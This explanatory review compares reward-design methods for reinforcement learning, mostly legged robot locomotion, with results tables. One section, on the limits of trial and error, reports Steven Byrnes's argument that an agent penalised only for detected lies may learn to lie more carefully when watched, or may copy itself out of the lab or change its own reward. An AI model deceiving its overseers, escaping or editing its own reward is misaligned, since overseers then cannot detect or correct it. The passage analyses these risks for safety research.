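In one example, a car's reward gives a return of 10 for a safe journey, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely 90 per cent of the time and crashes otherwise has an average return of 4, which is higher than the parked car's, although most people would prefer the parked car. These four options form six pairs, and the reward matches human preferences on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

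The example also shows a weakness of summarising a reward in one number. The single disagreement is about whether to accept a one-in-ten chance of a crash, which matters more than the other five pairs together. This reward favours driving whenever the chance of a crash, p, is below one in six, the solution to 10(1 − p) − 50p = 0. Knox and colleagues' proposed check on risk would reveal this directly.

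Computing the coefficient requires no training, so a designer who relies on it can't overfit the reward to a learning algorithm. Potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same states. But the coefficient covers only the behaviours in the set. A set of ordinary walks and falls would not have revealed that a policy can earn BIRD's humanoid reward by hopping backwards.

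Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When the practitioners saw only the rewards, they picked the one that led to better policies 65 per cent of the time. Seeing the coefficient as well raised this to 93 per cent, and adding a chart of the rankings raised it to 95 per cent. The researchers evaluated the rewards with three learning algorithms and many hyperparameter settings, which guards against the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found. However, the "expert" ranking of the behaviours came from the task metric rather than from people, whose rankings might contain mistakes.

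*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, on the harder task of writing a reward instead of choosing between two. Eleven practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing. All of them could see the return their reward gave to each recorded landing, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with those six people's rewards landed on the target pad 63 per cent of the time on average, against 20 per cent for the other five (p = 0.042 in a one-sided test). With such small groups, one or two skilled participants could account for much of the difference. Even with the coefficient, people adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it.

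The researchers therefore also had a program choose the weights. It used a smooth version of the coefficient, which limits the harm from mislabelled pairs because a pair of behaviours that the reward gets badly wrong has little influence on further learning. In the landing task, the learned weights led to 70 per cent success, against 50 per cent for the standard way of learning from preferences, a difference that could be due to chance. The environment's own hand-designed reward reached 100 per cent.

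The results were clearer in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. Muslimani and colleagues kept most of the reward fixed and learned only the weight for progress along the track, using pairs of laps labelled by lap time. The default weight of 1 gave an average lap time of 276.0 seconds. The standard method lowered the weight to 0.5, which gave 277.7 seconds, and the new method raised it to 7, which gave 270.7 seconds. The labels came from races with 19 cars, but the learned reward also worked when the agent drove all 552 cars in the game. This shows that a learned reward can carry over to new cars, but the researchers trained only one kind of agent, so they did not test whether it would carry over to new algorithms.

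### How far trial and error can go

A designer who tests a reward in simulation can throw away a bad policy and try again. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that this won't be enough for very capable future agents. If a reward has 100 adjustable settings and every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, no amount of tuning will make it safe. Researchers would first need a theory that identifies a type of reward for which some settings are safe.

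Byrnes thinks most rewards in use today are the wrong kind, because they depend only on what the agent visibly does. A penalty for lying that applies only when someone detects the lie in effect penalises getting caught. An agent that can plan and understands when people are watching may learn to lie more carefully, and more rounds of testing would reward it for doing so. Correcting the agent afterwards also comes too late if its first serious misbehaviour is to copy itself out of the laboratory or change its own reward.

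Designers who don't know the right reward in advance can still iterate safely if they have good checks for bad ones. Several of the checks described above can reveal a fault before an agent finds it. Computing the best policy exposed invalid rewards in Hungry Thirsty, and two hand-written policies exposed the fault in the humanoid benchmark. A designer could also write constraints that any acceptable reward must satisfy, and have a program search for rewards that meet them.

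Byrnes accepts that even a good theory would probably leave some settings that only experiments can determine, much as people differ in the strength of their drives and do badly at the extremes. The disagreement is about whether tests can reveal the failures that matter. Anyone watching a video can see a simulated humanoid flail, and nobody gets hurt. Tests of a more capable agent would have to detect behaviour that the agent has reason to hide, and also predict what it will do in situations they didn't cover.

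## What each approach costs in reliability and variety

Researchers usually compare a new reward with one alternative, so few experiments compare several approaches on the same robot. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) compares three approaches on a Unitree A1.

### Three rewards on one robot

The robot had to match commanded forward, sideways and turning speeds. The first reward covered only this task. The second added 13 hand-made style terms from earlier work by Rudin and colleagues, mostly penalties for faults that appear with the task-only reward. The third used an adversarial motion prior, which learned a style reward from 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. The table gives results in simulation, with speeds in metres per second.

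| Style reward | Cost of transport at 0.4 | Cost of transport at 1.6 | Actual speed at 0.4 | Actual speed at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.03 | 5.18 | 0.42 | 1.61 |
| 13 hand-made terms | 1.54 | 1.41 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Learned from the dog | 1.07 | 1.12 | 0.36 | 1.52 |

The policy trained on the task alone followed the speed command most closely at three of the four speeds tested. But it moved by vibrating the robot's feet violently against the ground, and the researchers did not risk running it on the real robot. Its power use per unit of weight (cost of transport multiplied by speed) rose by only about 40 per cent while the speed nearly quadrupled, so most of the energy probably went into the vibration.

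The policy trained on the dog's motion used the least energy, but it ran 4 to 10 per cent slower than commanded. Escontrela and colleagues suggest that it inherited the efficiency that dogs have evolved. A simpler explanation may be that the hand-made terms penalise torque but not mechanical power, which the cost of transport measures. A fourth version with only the task reward and an energy penalty would have been a useful test, and Fu and colleagues had already trained an A1 to walk that way.

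Each result has a plus-or-minus figure, such as 1.07 ± 0.05, but the paper doesn't explain what these figures measure and mentions no random seeds. They may reflect fluctuations in a single policy's performance, so they are not evidence about run-to-run variation.

The style reward did produce some variety within one policy. The robot paced at 1 metre per second and changed to a canter when the commanded speed rose to 2 metres per second, but an operator could not choose the gait separately from the speed.

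### Run-to-run variation when copying a video

In *CopyQuad*, Danesh, Hu and colleagues (2026) did report variation between seeds. They trained an ANYmal-D, a larger four-legged robot, to copy five animal movements, each from a single internet video filmed from the side. They rewarded the robot for matching the video's poses in order, and ran the training ten times for each movement. The table gives the average joint-angle error in simulation and its standard deviation between seeds. A robot that stood still would have had an error of 28 to 30 degrees on the three gaits.

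| Movement | Weights tuned for each movement | One set of weights for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Dog walk | 14.3° ± 1.4° | 18.1° ± 1.6° |
| Horse walk | 13.3° ± 1.7° | 15.7° ± 2.1° |
| Horse trot | 11.6° ± 1.3° | 13.4° ± 1.9° |
| Dog bow | 4.7° ± 0.3° | 4.2° ± 0.4° |
| Dog giving a paw | 8.3° ± 4.4° | 4.6° ± 0.7° |

With tuned weights, only the last movement, in which the robot has to balance on three legs while it raises a paw, varied much. One of the ten policies tipped over when the simulator weakened the motors. The shared weights gave a smaller error and much less variation on this movement. Danesh and colleagues had chosen the tuned weights from 27 combinations, perhaps with too few runs to notice that some policies would fall.

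These standard deviations show how consistently the policies matched the reference, not how closely they resembled one another.

The researchers also tried other rewards for the dog walk. With a reward for velocity alone, the robot reached 0.27 metres per second, close to the target of 0.29, but it walked in a crouch with its body 0.3 metres off the ground instead of 0.5. With an adversarial motion prior, it reached only 0.03 metres per second.

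Danesh and colleagues blame the single clip, which made it too easy for the discriminator to tell the robot from the animal. But the original video lasted 21 seconds, while Escontrela and colleagues had less than 5 seconds of motion in total, though it covered several gaits. Escontrela and colleagues also trained for 4 billion steps, whereas the policies in *CopyQuad* trained for at most about 49 million, so the prior may have needed more training.

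### Keeping several solutions

A single style rarely suits every kind of ground, so *Walk These Ways* lets an operator change the style of one trained policy. The robot can crouch to pass under a bar or stomp with its body high to climb stairs, but neither style works for both.

The operator can adjust eight parameters. Three set the relative timing of the feet, which determines the gait. The others set step frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and how high the feet swing. During training on a simulated Unitree Go1, the program picks one of four gaits at random: a trot, a pace, a bound, or a pronk, in which all four feet land together. It then picks random values for the other parameters.

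The reward has 18 terms. Two are for following speed commands, six are for following the operator's settings, including two clock-based terms for foot timing, and ten are fixed penalties, for example on slipping feet and high torque. With so many penalties, the robot could lose more by walking than it gains. The program therefore multiplies instead of adding:

r = r_task · exp(0.02 · r_style)

Here r_task is the sum of the two task terms and is never negative, and r_style is the sum of all the penalties and is never positive.

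| Behaviour | r_task | r_style | Added: r_task + 0.02 · r_style | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks as commanded in a poor style | 1.0 | −60 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| Stands still | 0.2 | −10 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Falls and ends the episode | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

If the program adds the reward terms, walking scores below zero, so the robot does better by standing still or falling over. Multiplying them instead rewards every step of progress on the task, and walking scores best.

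Multiplying the task and style rewards doesn't fully protect task performance. A policy that halves its task reward still increases its total reward if its style score rises by more than about 35 points, because exp(0.02 × 35) is about 2. The researchers therefore designed the style terms to avoid conflicts with the task. For example, a reward for keeping the feet a fixed distance apart would penalise a robot that turns quickly, so they made each foot's target position depend on the commanded speed.

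### Where the gaits succeed and what they cost

The researchers tested the policy on unfamiliar ground by putting the simulated robot among randomly placed platforms up to 16 cm high. They compared the policy's four gaits with a second policy that had the same task terms and fixed penalties but no adjustable settings. The table gives the share of the maximum reward earned for matching the commanded speed, and the share of a 10-second episode the robot lasted before failing.

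| Gait | Speed reward on flat ground | Speed reward among platforms | Time before failure among platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 0.95 | 0.80 | 88% |
| Pace | 0.91 | 0.76 | 87% |
| Bound | 0.88 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Pronk | 0.94 | 0.84 | 82% |
| No gait settings | 0.96 | 0.81 | 83% |

The trot lasted longest, and the pronk followed speed commands most closely, but these advantages were small. The trot lasted half a second longer than the policy without gait settings, and the bound did slightly worse than that policy. Almost all failures happened when the robot walked forwards.

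The differences were larger in demonstrations on a real Go1 robot, although these did not include success rates. The robot needed quick steps to sprint on slippery ground and slow steps with a high foot swing to climb stairs. The sprinting gait failed when someone shoved the robot's legs, while a gait with a wide stance and low foot swing withstood the shoves. The robot also lowered its body and crawled under a bar 22 cm off the ground.

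The adjustable policy was less accurate on the flat ground where it trained. The policy without gait settings earned 0.92 of the maximum reward for turning, against 0.89 for the adjustable policy's trot and 0.81 for its pace. The gap was widest when the robot had to run and turn fast at the same time. The gait settings helped reduce energy use, although neither policy was explicitly rewarded for saving energy. At 1 metre per second, the trot used 24 watts and the policy without gait settings used 35. At 3 metres per second, the trot used 98 watts, the policy without gait settings used 102, and bounding used 127.

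In the platform test, the standard deviation of the turning reward across three seeds was 0.06 without gait settings and at most 0.01 with them. This may mean that specifying the gait makes runs more alike, but three runs are very few, and the other measures differ less. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of eight tasks. The first three seeds were not enough to rank the methods. Using few seeds can also make the variation look smaller than it is.

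### Choosing a gait without an operator

A person has to pick the settings in *Walk These Ways*. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* uses a second policy to choose instead. The researchers first train one policy on all 11 gaits and freeze it. They then train the second to select a gait at each moment, rewarding it for saving power, keeping the body steady or moving the joints smoothly. Training for a new criterion takes minutes because the robot doesn't have to learn to walk again.

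The order of the two stages matters, because when the researchers trained gait selection and walking together, the policy typically settled on one gait and hardly explored the others.

The comparison covered seven kinds of terrain at five levels of difficulty and four speeds. The trot had the lowest cost of transport in only about a quarter of these 140 combinations, although it kept the body steadiest in more than half. Bounds and gallops did best across wide gaps. Each of the 11 gaits came first on at least one of the three measures in at least one combination, but this was easy to achieve with 420 chances. The rankings come from 100 simulated robots that all ran the same trained policy, so another training run might rank the gaits differently.

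The researchers also trained a policy with the same reward but let it coordinate its legs freely instead of imposing a gait. The best imposed gait performed better in most cases. They conclude that a gait that emerges by itself can be a local optimum. With the two policies together, real Go1 and Go2 robots walked or trotted on flat ground and switched to a bound or gallop at obstacles and gaps.

### Searching for a range of behaviours

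In all these methods, the designer decides in advance how the gaits may differ. Quality-diversity search looks for a large set of behaviours that differ from one another and are each as good as possible. A well-known version, MAP-Elites, works roughly like this:

1. The designer chooses a few measurements that describe a behaviour, such as the share of time each foot spends on the ground, and divides their possible values into cells.
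2. The program makes small random changes to a stored policy, tests the result and finds the cell it belongs to.
3. If the cell is empty, or the new policy earns more reward than the one stored there, the program stores the new policy.

With five levels of ground contact for each of four feet, the search can keep the best gait it finds in each of 625 cells, so a slow limp never competes with a fast trot. An underspecified reward does less harm here because the search doesn't have to choose between gaits that score equally.

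Such an archive can help a robot recover from damage. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) describes a method called Intelligent Trial and Error, in which a damaged robot tries archived behaviours and uses each result to predict which to try next. The robot can find a working gait within minutes.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes URSA, a method that learned a repertoire of behaviours directly on a real A1 robot from five hours of movement. URSA trains one policy that takes a description of a behaviour as an input. The policy earns reward for moving forwards, but its average behaviour must stay close to the description and the robot must stay upright. A second neural network learns the descriptions by compressing joint angles and similar measurements into two numbers. To keep the repertoire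 varied, URSA adds new behaviours as it finds them and discards whichever is most like its nearest neighbour.

In simulation, URSA's behaviours covered about four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. One of these learned a single gait, and the other learned eight that all had to score nearly as well as the best. The researchers then disabled joints or whole legs. URSA did best in five of nine damage scenarios in simulation and three of five on the real robot, though the real-robot results came from only two training runs. When a whole leg failed in simulation, the eight near-optimal gaits were often more useful than URSA's larger set. Grillotti and colleagues explain that many of URSA's behaviours share one network and rely on the same legs, so a single failure can impair many of them.

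People still wrote the forward reward, defined which states were safe and chose which measurements to compress in this experiment. If they had left out the rear-leg measurements, the robot would probably have learned fewer ways of using those legs.

Choosing a gait from a library after damage can also go wrong. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) tested this on a simulated six-legged robot with 24 candidate gaits and 108 combinations of damage and other conditions. A method inspired by Intelligent Trial and Error evaluated each gait in a trial of 0.75 to 1.5 seconds. Kim's method also predicted how well the gait would perform over a longer run, and its final gaits scored 0.106 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

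The same method scored only 0.086 higher than a robot that kept its original gait, so the robot that relied on short trials scored about 0.02 lower than the one that didn't adapt. Scores also stayed low for every method after the robot lost all or part of a leg. A large repertoire is useful only if the robot can tell which behaviour will last, and some damage may leave it with no good option.

### Rewarding differences directly

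Unsupervised skill discovery makes variety itself the source of reward. In DIAYN, an influential version, the program gives the policy a randomly chosen skill number *k*. A discriminator tries to guess that number from the robot's state *s*, and the policy earns

r = log q(k | s) − log p(k)

where q is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the right number and p is the chance of guessing it blindly. With 100 skills, a hopeless discriminator gives a reward of 0 and a perfect one gives log 100, or about 4.6. The robot therefore has to behave recognisably differently for each number. Nothing in the formula refers to walking.

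In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated A1 to learn 100 skills with a discriminator that received the robot's velocity, tilt and joint positions. The reward rose quickly, but most of the skills were standing still in different poses, which was enough for the discriminator to tell them apart.

Cui and colleagues addressed this by using three discriminators, one each for velocity, tilt and joints, and averaging their rewards. The velocity discriminator then can't tell skills apart if the robot stays still. The new skills covered 58.7 per cent of the range of velocities and tilts, compared with 22.2 per cent for the single discriminator and 49.6 per cent for the best alternative they tried. The skills also worked on a real A1 robot. But the method still needed six hand-written penalties, including ones for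 torque and collisions, and they don't report how much the set of skills varied between training runs.

Another method, METRA, gives the robot no reward for standing still. It learns a map of the robot's states in which two successive states can be at most 1 unit apart, assigns each skill a direction on the map, and rewards the robot only for moving in that direction. In *Divide, Discover, Deploy*, Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found that METRA works best for quantities that can keep changing, such as the robot's position on the floor, and DIAYN for bounded ones, such as its tilt, so they used each method for different parts of the robot's state.

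Researchers who used unsupervised methods to train a four-legged robot warn that rewards for diversity alone tend to produce aggressive or unsafe movement, because they don't account for what the hardware can withstand. The researchers added penalties, mirrored training data and a reward for a safe standing posture. The skills then transferred to a real robot without further training, and an operator could combine them, for example by making the robot duck while rotating. In 2022, *Walk These Ways* objected that unsupervised methods did not yet scale to real robots and gave people no meaningful controls. The newer results answer much of that objection, but partly by relying again on the designer's choices, such as the penalties and the posture reward.

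*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (Rho, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used variety only to find one good solution. A simulated A1 robot had to leap a 48 cm gap, climb a 25 cm platform or crawl through a 29 cm opening. The task reward was mainly for moving forwards. The program added a diversity reward, raising its weight when more diversity would help the task and lowering it otherwise. In five runs per task, this did better than the task reward alone, which suggests that the simple reward was adequate and the search was the problem.

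The skills became more alike as training went on. The table shows the share of randomly chosen skills that solved the task early and late in training.

| Task | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Leap | 43% | 97% |
| Climb | 31% | 65% |
| Crawl | 20% | 60% |

All the skills share one network, so when one skill finds a solution, it spreads to the rest. Rho and colleagues welcome this because nobody has to search for the skill that works, but the final policy also loses much of its variety. A designer who wants a range of skills for unfamiliar ground would have to stop them from converging and accept that many will fail at the original task.

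### The four approaches side by side

Learned behaviours can vary without a more complicated reward. The simulated athlete in *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* learned eight activities, including hurdling, running backwards and hopping on one leg, with the same reward for speed and for avoiding strain on the joints. The main difference between activities was the rules for ending an episode. Hopping episodes, for instance, ended if the left foot touched the ground. Each activity needed its own policy, so the variety was between policies rather than within one.

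In the table below, "measured" means there is an experimental result, even if only for one robot. "Argued" means researchers give reasons or examples without a direct test, and "unknown" means neither is available. The entries on designer effort are all "argued", because researchers compared the trained robots but not the hours people spent on them. Except for the two platform results, which come from the same test, the entries come from different robots and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the approaches.

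| | Goal only | Hand-shaped | Imitation | Adjustable rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer effort | Argued: few reward terms, but the terrain, limits and stopping rules need care | Argued: up to several months of tuning | Argued: one formula serves many movements, but recordings must fit the robot | Argued: a few settings describe a gait, but a policy with many settings needs many terms |
| Data needed | Measured: none | Measured: none | Measured: from 4.5 seconds to hours of motion | Measured: none for clock-based rewards, expert runs for temporal-logic thresholds |
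| Run-to-run variation | Measured: very similar energy use in 12 runs on a Go2, but different gaits among simulated humanoids | Unknown for gaits: the ten-run benchmark compares returns | Measured: small for steady walks, large for some cartwheels and a three-legged balance | Measured: similar energy use in five runs on Cassie, with no direct comparison of gaits |
| Variety within a policy | Measured: one gait at every speed on a Go2, several on a Go1 with a different energy term | Argued: usually one style, which training settles by chance | Measured: a pace, a trot and a canter from one style reward | Measured: four gaits with adjustable posture and steps |
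| Adaptation to new conditions | Measured: training on hurdles helped with changed friction and slopes in some tests | Measured: lasted 83% of the episode among unfamiliar platforms | Measured: tracking did poorly with moved boxes until each had a new reference | Measured: lasted 82 to 88% of the episode among the same platforms, depending on the gait |
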